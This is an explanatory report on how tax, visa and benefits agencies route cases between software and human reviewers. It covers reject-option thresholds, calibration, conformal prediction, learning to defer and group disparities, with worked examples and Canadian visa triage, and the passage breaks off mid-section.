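# Human review of automated decisions in tax, visa and benefits administration

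## How casework is divided between software and officials

Tax offices, immigration departments and benefits agencies decide, in very large numbers of cases, whether a tax return is correct, a visitor may stay or a claimant qualifies for support. Many of them now use software to sort incoming cases. The software settles some cases alone, or lets them pass, and sends the rest to an official. This sorting is called case routing, or triage. Sending a case to an official is called a referral, and the official who examines it is the reviewer, whatever title the agency uses. The routing rules therefore determine whose cases a person will examine.

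### Why agencies route cases

The most obvious reason for using software is the volume of applications. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, finalised 1,530,125 visitor visa applications between 1 January and 31 July 2026, about 7,200 a day including weekends. Another 327,980 were still waiting, according to IRCC's *Key numbers on Canadian immigration* (2026). IRCC's *Processing Times, Backlogs and Service Delivery* (2025) lists technology that supports employees among the department's remedies for backlogs, along with limits on how many applications it takes in.

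Tax authorities are concerned with lost revenue. *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), from the United Kingdom's tax authority, HMRC, estimates the difference between tax due and tax paid at a provisional £59.2 billion. Evasion accounts for only 12% of that, while carelessness makes up 35% and error 16%, so an authority that pursued only evaders would miss most of the gap. Closer checking requires more staff, and the government has allotted HMRC £1.7 billion over four years for 5,500 more compliance staff and 2,400 more to manage debts.

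The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to about 24.3 million people. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion in the financial year ending in 2026. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports a qualified audit opinion because of fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension.

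How much of this is fraud is disputed. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from two American advocacy groups, holds that fraud by recipients is rare and makes up a small part of improper spending. DWP attributes 2.2 of its 3.2 percentage points to fraud, 0.6 to mistakes by claimants and 0.4 to mistakes by officials. The claims concern different countries, and the American one relies on studies of food assistance. Definitions probably matter too, since DWP's checkers may class an overpayment as fraud if they suspect fraudulent intent. An agency has much more use for software that picks out suspects if it believes its losses come from fraud rather than honest mistakes.

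### One claim, from submission to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker, Leena, loses her job and applies online for unemployment benefit. Leena and her agency are invented, but the checks follow those that *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration* (Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann, 2023) describes at the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund.

Leena's form goes to software rather than an official. The software checks government registers for three facts: that she has registered as unemployed, that she has at least 12 months of insured work in the previous 36, and that her last job ended against her will. Her former employer made the entry about how the job ended. An official may step in at this stage if a register entry is blank or two registers disagree, though an agency could instead treat a blank as a failed condition.

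The next step is scoring, which the Estonian procedure does not include. A model compares Leena's claim with past claims and produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to involve fraud, error or ineligibility. The agency sends a case to a reviewer if its score reaches 0.80. Leena's score is 0.07, so her claim stays on the automatic route. No official takes part in scoring or routing her claim, but officials chose the data and set the threshold months earlier.

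With the three facts confirmed and a low score, the software issues the award. If Leena's employer had dismissed her but recorded a resignation, the claim would fail a legal condition. At one agency, a reviewer would then open the file, might phone both parties, and could find the mistake, while at another the software would send a refusal that no official had read. A refusal is an adverse decision, a term that also covers debts, penalties and any other outcome against the person.

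Leena can appeal, and for many claimants the appeal is the first time a person looks at the file. But since January 2024, Finnish Customs has been able to settle some requests for review automatically, provided it gives customers what they asked for.

Zolkin and colleagues defend automatic refusals without a prior hearing. They argue that the decision rests on register data, which the applicant's objections cannot change, so a hearing would not alter the outcome. (Zolkin worked at the Fund when the article appeared.) This argument is sound only if the registers are right. Leena knows that her register data is wrong and would have said so at a hearing.

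### Written rules and learned models

The register checks in Leena's case are hand-written rules. Someone set the conditions in advance, and the same facts always produce the same result. Finland's Legal Register Centre, which handles requests for more time to pay, gives a real example in its *Decisions on the use of automation*. Software decides a request only if the applicant has complied with any previous payment decision, has sent only one such application that day, and meets a few further conditions. Otherwise, an employee processes the request.

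In a learned model, a program derives the conditions from past cases instead of a person writing them. It finds which features went with which known outcomes, then applies those patterns to new cases to produce a probability. The weakness is that the recorded outcomes are what officials decided, which is not always what the law required. A model that learns from approvals estimates how likely an officer is to approve. If officers refused some group too readily for years, the model will tend to reproduce that bias.

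An agency can also combine the two methods. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department derives some of its rules by machine learning, and that lawyers, policy staff and migration officers examine them before use. In Finland, Kela, the national social insurance institution, and Traficom, the transport and communications agency, use no machine learning in their automated decisions.

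Rule-based systems can cause harm even when anyone can read the rules. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point to repeated failures of these systems in American health coverage, food assistance and unemployment insurance. Programmers can mistranslate the law into code, the input data can be wrong, and no caseworker remains to notice unusual circumstances. A coding error also reaches more people than a caseworker's misreading of a rule, because it affects every claimant to whom the rule applies rather than a single caseload.

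### Four routing designs

In the design this report calls approve-or-refer, software approves routine cases and refers the rest to officials, who make every refusal. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses this design for visitor records, which let visitors extend their stay. The tool approves eligibility in the most routine applications, and officers assess eligibility in the others. Officers also do the background checks and make the final decision on every application.

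In risk flagging, software refers only the cases that look suspect to officials and lets the rest through. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes such a system for people who ask for money before their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. Employees examine the high-risk requests, and the others go through automatically. German law has allowed a similar arrangement for tax since 2017, according to Braun Binder's *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* (2020). Officials check the returns that a largely secret risk system selects.

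In two-way automation, software approves some cases, refuses others and refers the rest to officials. The textbook version sorts cases by their estimated probability of eligibility, for example approving those above 0.95, refusing those below 0.05 and referring those in between. No clear public example has been found of a tax, visa or benefits agency that does this. The closest examples use fixed rules.

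Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, awards child benefit automatically. It also denies social assistance automatically when an applicant has not sent in bank statements and nothing else rules out automation. Its staff decide matters that call for case-by-case deliberation. The Estonian Fund began automatic grants in October 2019 and added automatic refusals in February 2023. Brazil's social security institute, the INSS, comes close to the same arrangement. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (2024), a study of government audits there, finds faster grants but also more automatic denials and new barriers for people with few digital skills. In the Finnish and Estonian systems, officials get the questions that the legal rules cannot settle, which are not necessarily the ones a statistical model would most often get wrong.

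The remaining design, sort-and-sign, leaves every decision to a person and has software arrange the files. IRCC's software sorts study permit applications into bins by complexity and the expertise they need, without making a recommendation, and an officer decides each one. In some of its work, the Finnish registration authority PRH also has its system prepare a draft decision, which an officer verifies and finalises. PRH does not class this as automated decision-making, but a draft influences the officer more than a bin number does. It exposes the officer to the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should outweigh it.

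### Risk, uncertainty and complexity

People often speak of referring "difficult" cases to officials, but "difficult" can mean several things. Suppose two requests for a benefit advance have fraud scores of 0.98 and 0.50. Suppose also that the scores are well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 98 of every 100 requests scored 0.98 turn out to be fraudulent.

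The request at 0.98 is high in risk and low in uncertainty. Uncertainty is the chance that the software's best answer is wrong. For a calibrated score *p* and a yes-or-no question, that chance is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Here the best answer is "fraud", and it will be wrong about twice in a hundred. At 0.50 the risk is lower and the uncertainty is as high as it can be, since either answer will be wrong half the time. The choice of measure changes who sees an official:

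| Fraud score | Chance that the best answer is wrong | Risk flagging, threshold 0.80 | Two-way automation, uncertain band 0.20 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | paid automatically | paid automatically |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | paid automatically | sent to a reviewer |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | sent to a reviewer | refused automatically |

A request that is 98% certain to be fraudulent can still be worth a reviewer's time. The score describes a group of similar requests, two in every hundred of which are honest, and a reviewer can identify those two only by looking into each claimant. A refusal may also do enough harm to justify the inquiry. But this choice has a drawback in the row above, where half of the requests that the agency pays without review are fraudulent.

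Complexity, meaning how much work or expertise a file demands, is distinct from both fraud risk and uncertainty. IRCC's example of a less complex study permit application is one from a person under 21 with all the required documents and nothing adverse on file. A widow's claim involving pension rights in three countries may have a fraud score of 0.02 and still take an official a full day. A one-page claim that depends on whether two people live as a couple may be almost equally likely to be decided either way. In decision theory, the uncertain cases generally go to people. IRCC's tools select cases for complexity, and DWP's model selects them for suspected fraud.

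### Other grounds for referral

Some referrals to officials don't depend on a score. Some depend on whether the outcome is adverse. At Finnish Customs, an official must issue any decision on a review request that goes against the customer, and at DWP an employee makes every decision to decline an advance. Other referrals depend on whether the law lets an authority choose between several lawful outcomes. A fixed rule provides no basis for choosing between them, so Traficom leaves matters that need case-by-case assessment to an official.

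Anyone who receives an automated refusal can also request an administrative review, according to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*. This safeguard works only for people who understand the refusal letter and act on it. For some student aid, Kela automatically issues a proposed decision, which becomes final unless the student requests a review.

Agencies can also refer cases to reviewers at random. DWP mixes a control group of randomly selected cases, whatever their risk score, in with its high-risk referrals. Without such a group, an agency that flags cases by risk learns little about what its software misses, because nobody examines the cases that score below the threshold.

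### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

The government bears the initial cost of a wrong approval, though the claimant may later have to repay the money. DWP recovered £0.6 billion of overpaid Universal Credit in the financial year ending in 2026. A wrong refusal harms the applicant immediately and is harder to count. DWP's checkers examine a sample of awards, so their £1.2 billion underpayment figure is a poor guide to how many people the department wrongly refused.

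Under approve-or-refer and risk flagging, the software can wrongly approve a case on its own, but it cannot refuse one without an official's signature. Under two-way automation, it can wrongly approve or wrongly refuse a case with no official involved.

Wrong refusals are rarely measured, but Brazil's federal court of accounts measured them in an audit of the INSS. Folhapress reports that the audit found wrong refusals in 13.2% of the cases that staff handled in 2023 and 10.94% of the cases that software handled between January and May 2024. These rates do not establish that the software did better, because the periods differ and staff may well have received the harder claims. Press accounts also disagree about what the rates measure. Folhapress presents them as shares of all cases processed, while Imenes (2025) takes the 10.94% as a share of automatic refusals. If the software refused half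 of the claims it handled, about one claimant in eighteen received a wrong refusal on Imenes's reading, and about one in nine on Folhapress's.

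## Theory: which cases to send to a person and where to set the threshold

An agency that can assign a loss to a wrong approval, a wrong refusal and a review can calculate which claims to refer to a person. The method comes from engineering. Chow (1957) was designing a system to read printed characters, and he let it decline a character instead of guessing. He assigned a loss to each type of error, each rejection and each correct reading, then looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. Researchers call this the reject option. The term can confuse in benefits work, because a "rejected" claim in this sense is one that the machine leaves for a person to decide, and the claimant may still get the money.

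### The reject-option rule

Let *p* be the probability that a claimant is eligible, given everything the software knows about the claim. Let *A* be the cost of a wrong approval, *R* the cost of a wrong refusal and *c* the cost of a review. If the software approves, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so approval has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Refusal has an expected cost of *pR*. A review costs *c* either way, provided the reviewer never errs. Taking the cheapest of the three gives the rule:

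- approve automatically if (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *c*, that is, if *p* is above 1 − *c*/*A*;
- refuse automatically if *pR* is less than *c*, that is, if *p* is below *c*/*R*;
- refer everything in between.

Suppose a review costs Leena's agency €20, a wrong approval €500 and a wrong refusal €2,000. Approval is cheaper than review when *p*, the probability that the claimant is eligible, is above 0.96, and refusal is cheaper when *p* is below 0.01. An official should review every case in between. Leena's risk score of 0.07, read as a 7% chance that she is ineligible, means *p* is 0.93. Paying her without a review has an expected cost of €35, so this rule sends her claim to an official, although the agency had let it through because her score was below its risk threshold of 0.80.

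Unequal error costs also change the probability at which a review is most valuable. Here it is *p* = 0.20, where automatic approval and automatic refusal each have an expected cost of €400. It would be 0.50 if every error cost the same. A claim at 0.50 is more uncertain, but approving it has an expected cost of only €250. Since the better automatic decision never has an expected cost above €400, a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

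The textbook version assigns both kinds of error a cost of 1. If a review costs 0.2, the software decides cases with an estimated probability above 0.8 or below 0.2 and refers the rest, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the software's estimates need to be accurate near the thresholds but can be rough elsewhere. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's approach to unequal costs, provided that an error costs more than a review and a review costs more than a correct automatic decision. The general rule, which covers any number of possible answers and any set of error costs, is to refer a case when the expected loss from the best automatic answer exceeds the cost of review (Franc, Prusa and Voracek,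 *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021).

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Officials err too, and the rule has to charge for it. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, write the cost of consulting an expert as the expected loss from that expert's errors plus a fee. Suppose the reviewer gets 5% of eligible claims and 5% of ineligible claims wrong. A review then costs

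20 + 0.05 × [2,000*p* + 500(1 − *p*)] = 45 + 75*p*.

Approval is cheaper than this when 500(1 − *p*) is less than 45 + 75*p*, which happens above about 0.791. Refusal is cheaper when 2,000*p* is less than 45 + 75*p*, which happens below about 0.023. An error rate that many managers would accept has taken a large slice off the top of the band, and Leena, at 0.93, goes back to the automatic route. The band keeps shrinking as reviewers get worse:

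| Reviewer's error rate | Refuse automatically below | Approve automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.960 |
| 5% | 0.023 | 0.791 |
| 10% | 0.038 | 0.662 |
| 25% | 0.089 | 0.406 |

Most of the shrinkage is at the upper end. Claimants there are probably eligible, so a careless reviewer has many chances to refuse someone wrongly, which costs €2,000, and few chances to catch a wrong approval, which costs €500. An agency cannot set the upper threshold without knowing its reviewers' error rate, and few agencies measure it.

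### Who sets the prices

Choosing the three costs is harder than the arithmetic. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of a review is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error. This is normal in a benefits office, where a review takes 40 minutes of an official's time and a wrong refusal may leave a family without income for two months. Someone in authority has to decide how much staff time preventing such a refusal is worth.

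The thresholds depend on whose losses the agency counts. If it counts only its own spending, a wrong refusal costs it only the occasional appeal, say €100 on average. With a perfect reviewer, the lower threshold then rises from 0.01 to 0.20, and the software refuses a claimant who has a 19% chance of being entitled to the money. The rule is still optimal if the agency gives no weight to what happens to the people it refuses.

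Reviews also make claimants wait longer. If the agency values that delay at €60 and includes it in the cost of a review, the total is €80. The upper threshold then falls to 0.84, which spares many honest people the wait, but the lower threshold rises to 0.04, so more claims are refused automatically. Whoever proposed counting the delay probably did not intend that increase in refusals.

### When only a person may refuse

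Some agencies may not let software refuse anyone, for legal or other reasons. The choice is then between automatic approval and review, so the review band has no lower limit. Its upper limit stays the same because it depends only on the comparison between approval and review. Every claim from 0 to 0.96 therefore goes to an official if the reviewer is perfect, and every claim from 0 to about 0.791 if the reviewer errs in 5% of cases.

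Banning automatic refusal can cost more than the errors it prevents. For 10,000 claims at *p* = 0.002, automatic refusal would wrong 20 eligible people, at a cost of €40,000 on the agency's own valuation, while reviewing every claim would cost €200,000. But this comparison depends on the 0.002 being accurate. If 3% of the claims are in fact eligible, automatic refusal wrongs 300 people and costs €600,000. The ban protects against such errors in the model's probabilities, so its value depends on how far the agency can trust the model.

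### A fixed number of reviewers

In practice, an agency usually has a set number of staff who can review a limited number of files, rather than paying for each review separately. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting the share of cases referred when the exact cost of a referral is unknown and the bottleneck is how fast staff can process referrals. It credits Chow's 1957 paper with solving both this version of the problem and the one in which each referral has a known cost.

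Suppose 10,000 claims arrive in a month, and the staff can review 1,200.

| *p* | Claims | Expected loss per claim if software may approve or refuse | Expected loss per claim if software may only approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,000 | €5 | €5 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | €25 | €25 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | €100 | €100 |
| 0.50 | 500 | €250 | €250 |
| 0.20 | 300 | €400 | €400 |
| 0.005 | 200 | €10 | €497.50 |

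The €20 rule would refer 3,800 of these claims, more than three times what the staff can handle. The best use of 1,200 reviews is to sort the claims by expected loss and work down the list, so the threshold becomes a position in this list. If the software is allowed to refuse claims, reviewers take the 300 claims at 0.20, the 500 at 0.50 and then 400 of the 1,000 at 0.80. Franc and colleagues prove that this policy is best when coverage, the share of cases the software decides without a reviewer, is fixed. Their solution chooses at random among claims tied at the cut-off, though ties are rare when scores have many decimal places. They also solve a third version, in which the agency fixes the error rate it will tolerate and refers as few cases as possible, and the solution has the same form.

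This kind of cut-off shifts with the workload. If claims double and staff numbers do not, the 1,200 reviews go to 600 claims at 0.20 and 600 of the 1,000 claims at 0.50, and officials review none at 0.80. Two people with identical claims can get different treatment because one applied in a busy month. The cut-off can also be used to estimate the value of extra staff time. In the quieter month, one more review would cost €20 and save €100.

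The last column of the table shows what happens if the software may only approve. Every unreviewed claim is then paid, and the loss from paying it rises steadily as *p* falls. The reviewers therefore start with the 200 claims at 0.005, which are almost certain to fail, and move up through the claims at 0.20 and 0.50 until they have done 200 of those at 0.80. This is risk flagging, the design that DWP uses for benefit advances. Agencies that refer suspicious cases therefore depart less than they seem to from the theory, which refers uncertain ones. Under the theory, an agency that forbids automatic refusal and has too few staff to review every doubtful claim should review the highest risks first, provided the score measures ineligibility in general rather than fraud alone.

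One can also work backwards from a threshold to the review cost it implies. Leena's agency reviews only claims with a risk score of 0.80 or more. Assuming reviewers make no mistakes and a wrong approval costs €500, that threshold makes sense only if a review costs €400. Either reviewers' time is extremely scarce there, or the agency set the threshold without doing this calculation.

### Coverage and error

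If the software refers more cases to a person, it should make fewer mistakes on those it still decides. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this, which is to plot the error rate against the share of cases referred. Chow's second paper on the subject, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derives a general relation between the two. If the system is optimal, an agency can calculate the error rate from the referral rates alone, without checking any answers. This would help an agency with no audit budget, but it works only if the probabilities are correct.

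*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that refers every wrong answer before any right one, which gives the best possible curve. If software gets 90% of 10,000 claims right when it decides them all, the first 1,000 referrals under ideal ordering are the 1,000 mistakes, and no errors remain among the automatic decisions at 90% coverage. At 95% coverage, only 500 of the mistakes have gone to reviewers. The other 500 are among the 9,500 automatic decisions, an error rate of 5.3%.

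Real systems fall short of this, and Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources. First, some files don't contain enough information to decide the claim. Second, the model may be too simple for the task. Third, the agency may have tested it on too few cases to place the threshold accurately. Fourth, the population may have changed, or the training may have gone slightly wrong. Fifth, the software orders cases badly, giving some wrong answers higher confidence scores than some right ones.

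Confident errors are the most serious of these for claimants, because no practicable threshold catches them. In the version of Leena's case where her employer dismissed her but recorded a resignation, every register shows that she left by choice, and the software puts her *p* at 0.005. If employers falsify one such entry in 200, that figure is right for people with her record, even though hers is false. More data from the same registers will not help her, but a phone call might.

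### Calibration

The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.96 are valid only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose 1,000 claims have a score of 0.97 but only 90% of them are eligible. The agency expects 30 wrong approvals at a total cost of €15,000, but it gets 100, costing €50,000. Reviewing all 1,000 claims with perfect reviewers would have cost €20,000. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class and report that this has advantages on satellite and aerial images.

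The standard repair is to compare scores with outcomes on cases already decided and rescale them, so that 0.97 becomes 0.90. This corrects a threshold based on costs, but Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling has little effect on how well a system chooses which cases to refer if the scores stay in the same order, because the same cases remain at the bottom. Moving a confident error down the list requires better information about each case or the combined output of several different models. Their experiments used synthetic data and standard image and language tests, but the argument about order is mathematical and applies equally to benefit claims.

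Unequal costs create one exception. Where software may both approve and refuse, the queue is ordered by expected loss, and a claim with *p* = 0.10 has the same expected loss as one with *p* = 0.60 (€200 each). Rescaling can change which comes first. Rescaling does not change the order where software may only approve, because the order then depends on *p* alone.

An agency can ask a language model how confident it is in each answer. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the models they tested tended to give confidence figures that were too high, and that more capable models did better but were still unreliable. Those models are several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones, but it does show what an agency would have to check before using stated confidence to route claims. The figures must match the frequency of correct answers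 on the agency's own decided cases, and they must vary between claims. If a model reports 95% confidence on 9,000 of 10,000 claims, its figures may be well calibrated on average, but the agency cannot use them to choose which of those 9,000 to send to a person.

### Unfamiliar claims and changed populations

A probability near 0.50 is only one sign that software should decline to decide a case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous claim resembles past claims that went both ways. A novel claim resembles few or no past claims, so a model can give it a probability of 0.99 that past claims don't support. An example would be the first pension claim by a refugee from a newly recognised country.

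Chow's rule accounts for ambiguous cases but not unfamiliar ones, because Chow assumed that the designer already had adequate statistics on the characters and the noise. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (Feng, Sondhi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that accounts for both. The software decides a case only if the expected saving over a referral, multiplied by how common such cases are, exceeds a set minimum. A sufficiently rare type of case therefore goes to a person even when the estimated risk of error is low. The paper gives minority populations with few observations as a reason for the extra condition. On records from intensive care patients, its model outperformed existing approaches, including for age groups that were absent from the training data.

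In a benefits agency, this means that people with unusual circumstances get a human decision, which may be what they need, but they wait longer than everyone else.

Populations also change after the agency has set its thresholds. If a factory closes or Parliament amends the definition of a household, the share of claims scoring 0.97 that are eligible may no longer be 97%. The agency may not notice the change unless a random control group includes some of these claims.

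### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction replaces this assumption with a test on past cases. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) explain the method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* and use it to route cases.

The agency first sets aside decided claims whose correct answers it knows, say 999 of them. For each one it records the correct answer's "surprise", which is 1 minus the probability the software gave that answer. It then picks a tolerated miss rate, say 5%, and finds the surprise level that 95% of the correct answers fall at or below, which here is the 950th smallest value. Suppose that value is 0.70. For each new claim, the software lists every answer whose surprise is 0.70 or less. If the probability of "eligible" is *p* = 0.92, "eligible" has a surprise of 0.08 and "ineligible" has 0.92, so the software lists only "eligible"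 and gives that answer. At *p* = 0.55 both answers qualify, and the claim goes to a reviewer. The referral band in this example runs from *p* = 0.30 to *p* = 0.70.

The method guarantees that the list contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time, even if the software's probabilities are badly calibrated. The only requirement is that new claims come from the same mix as the old ones, with no pattern in their order. With a poor model, the lists are longer and more claims go to people.

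The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it covers all claims, including the referred ones. A list with both answers can't miss, so every miss is on a claim that the software decided alone. If 4,000 of 10,000 claims have two answers listed and 6,000 have one, the 500 permitted misses are all among the 6,000, and the error rate for automatic decisions can reach 8.3%. Second, the 95% is an average over everyone. An agency would meet it with a 3% miss rate for 9,000 claimants and a 23% miss rate for the remaining 1,000. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about average guarantees and suggest measuring the rate separately for groups that the agency names in advance.

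Some claims may end up with no listed answer, and what that means depends on the scoring method. With the simple measure of surprise used here, Bary and colleagues treat an empty list as a sign of ambiguity and refer the case to a person. With two other measures, an empty list usually indicates extreme confidence, and they accept the model's answer. An agency that bought such a system without checking which measure it uses could accept the model's answer on its hardest claims instead of sending them to a person.

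### Learning to defer

All the rules so far refer cases where the software is weak, but a person may do no better on those cases. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two claims. The first depends on whether two flatmates live as a couple. The software has a 60% chance of being right, and an official who reads the same thin file has the same chance or slightly less, perhaps 55%. The second depends on why a job ended. The software is 90% likely to be right, and an official who phones the employer is 99% likely. A rule that refers the claim the software is more likely to get wrong would choose the first and gain nothing, while referring the second would raise the chance of a correct decision by nine percentage points.

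Madras and colleagues built this comparison into the training of the software in 2018, in a method called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag supplied a sounder training method in 2020. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, restate the resulting rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the software to be right about the case. Raghu and colleagues made a similar argument in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), which estimates the errors of both the algorithm and the doctors on each medical image and assigns the doctors' effort accordingly. When some errors are more serious than others, the comparison is between expected losses. The reviewer with a 5% error rate in the worked example is a simple case of this.

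Training a system to choose between experts takes a lot of data. The trained systems that Bary and colleagues compared with their own conformal method needed between 8,000 and 50,000 labelled cases from each expert, while theirs needed 840 to 1,500. Their method first lists the answers that remain plausible, then chooses the expert who is best at telling those answers apart. It matched or beat the trained systems in some settings, on photographs of everyday objects and on skin lesions with simulated experts. A pensions office might use the same idea to send a claim involving work abroad to the colleague who knows foreign contribution records.

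Suitable data is even harder to find. Training compares the official's answer with the correct one, but many agencies have only the official's answer on file. Software trained on such records would learn to treat officials as always right. It would then send them far too many cases, or as many as the budget allowed, without identifying the ones where officials actually help. Appeals and independent re-checks of closed files can supply better answers, but appeals cover only the decisions that people contest.

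In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) object to handing cases over at all. They construct a task with four possible answers, where two yes-or-no facts determine which is correct. The software sees one fact and the expert sees the other. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does any better. A system that combines the two facts is always right. In a benefits office, the software may hold the contribution record while the official learns from a phone call why the job ended. On this argument, the official should supply the missing fact and then decide on all the evidence. Pugnana and colleagues prove that a system with a limited budget should ask for human input on the cases where it reduces expected loss the most. This is the queue from the staffing example with a better measure of benefit.

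Montreuil and colleagues also let the system choose what extra information the expert should get. Information is worth buying if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a statement from the employer costs €10 and cuts the reviewer's error rate from 5% to 1%. For a claim at *p* = 0.50, the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes falls from €62.50 to €12.50, a saving of €50, so the statement is worth buying.

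### Reviewers whose accuracy drifts

A reviewer's error rate also changes over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Most learning-to-defer systems assume a constant error rate, so Mou and colleagues built one that accounts for the time and the expert's recent right and wrong answers.

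They first tested it on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than routing that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. A test on chest X-rays also showed an improvement, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated fatigue to make differences between methods visible. These experiments are decent evidence that the method can track an expert's accuracy as they tire, but only indirect evidence that it would help in a visa office, because none of them involved deciding claims.

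In the worked example, an official who errs in 5% of cases in the morning and 10% in the afternoon should review claims scoring up to 0.791 in the morning but only up to 0.662 in the afternoon. A claim scoring 0.70 would then go to a reviewer in the morning but be paid automatically in the afternoon, which is efficient but would be hard to explain to a claimant.

Such a system learns about an official's accuracy only from the cases it refers to them, so if it stops referring cases to a tired official, it can't detect when the official has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still referring an occasional case to check. They also warn that managers could use a running record of each official's mistakes to monitor staff.

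### Groups for whom abstention raises error

Referring the least certain cases to a person nearly always lowers the average error rate among the remaining cases, but it may not lower the rate for every group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2021) examined five image and text datasets and found that withholding predictions on uncertain cases could widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining cases fell as the software withheld more predictions. The effect was strongest where a model had learned to rely on a feature that usually goes with the right answer but fails for a particular group.

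For example, a hypothetical benefits model has learned to treat a long, unbroken job as a sign of eligibility. This works for people with steady careers, and the few mistakes the model makes about them are mostly low-confidence ones. For people with many short jobs, it gets some cases wrong with high confidence and others right with low confidence.

| Group | Claims | Wrong if software decides all | Claims referred | Software's wrong answers among those referred | Error rate among the rest |
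|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 9,000 | 450 (5.0%) | 900 | 400 | 0.6% |
| Many short jobs | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) | 300 | 30 | 24.3% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 650 (6.5%) | 1,200 | 430 | 2.5% |

The overall error rate has dropped by more than half, but for people with many short jobs the error rate among automatic decisions has gone up, because referral removed 270 right answers and only 30 wrong ones. A manager who looks only at the bottom row would see a success. A check on who gets human attention would also suggest that the agency was treating this group generously, since it refers 30% of their cases and 10% of the other group's.

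The same thing can happen when software estimates an amount, such as income for a tax assessment, instead of giving a yes or no. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah and colleagues (2022) show that a minority group's errors can grow as the software makes fewer estimates. They propose requiring that accuracy improve for every group as the number of estimates falls, and they give conditions on the model under which it will. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped all groups when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for each. Both remedies change the model, whereas moving the threshold alone would not have fixed the problem in the table above, because the software gave the 170 remaining wrong answers with high confidence.

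Human review leaves the people with short jobs worse off overall if reviewers make more errors than the software on the referred claims. The software was wrong on 10% of the 300 claims it referred. If reviewers err on 5% of them, the group receives 185 wrong decisions in total, compared with 200 without review. If they err on 15%, the total rises to 215.

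## Official records and inspections: visa triage in Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has published the sequence of steps its software follows in handling a visitor-visa application, and many of the safeguards. It does not publish the rules, to prevent fraud, so outsiders cannot check its thresholds against the costs and probabilities that the theory requires. The United Kingdom's Home Office disclosed less about its visa software, and much of what the public knows came from an inspector and a lawsuit.

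### The route of a visitor-visa application

IRCC began automated triage in 2018 with visa applications from China and India, which send large numbers. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canadas Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, counts three systems by 2020, one for online applications from China and two for applications from India. In January 2022 the department updated its models for China and India and added one for all other countries. All of them work the same way, according to IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026), a briefing note for the immigration minister.

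A visa depends on two findings, eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility means the applicant meets the conditions of the visa, such as being likely to leave at the end of the stay. Admissibility means nothing bars the applicant from entry, such as a criminal record or a security risk. The visitor-visa software can approve only eligibility.

When someone in India applies to visit Canada, the immigration department first checks the application against rules written by experienced officers. The rules flag files that need extra documents, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone, and applicants with features that officers associate with ineligibility or inadmissibility, such as a past conviction. Flagged files go straight to an officer for a full review. *Promoting Fairness in Canadian Immigration Decisions*, a report by the immigration committee of the House of Commons of Canada,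 describes this process using the department's written answers.

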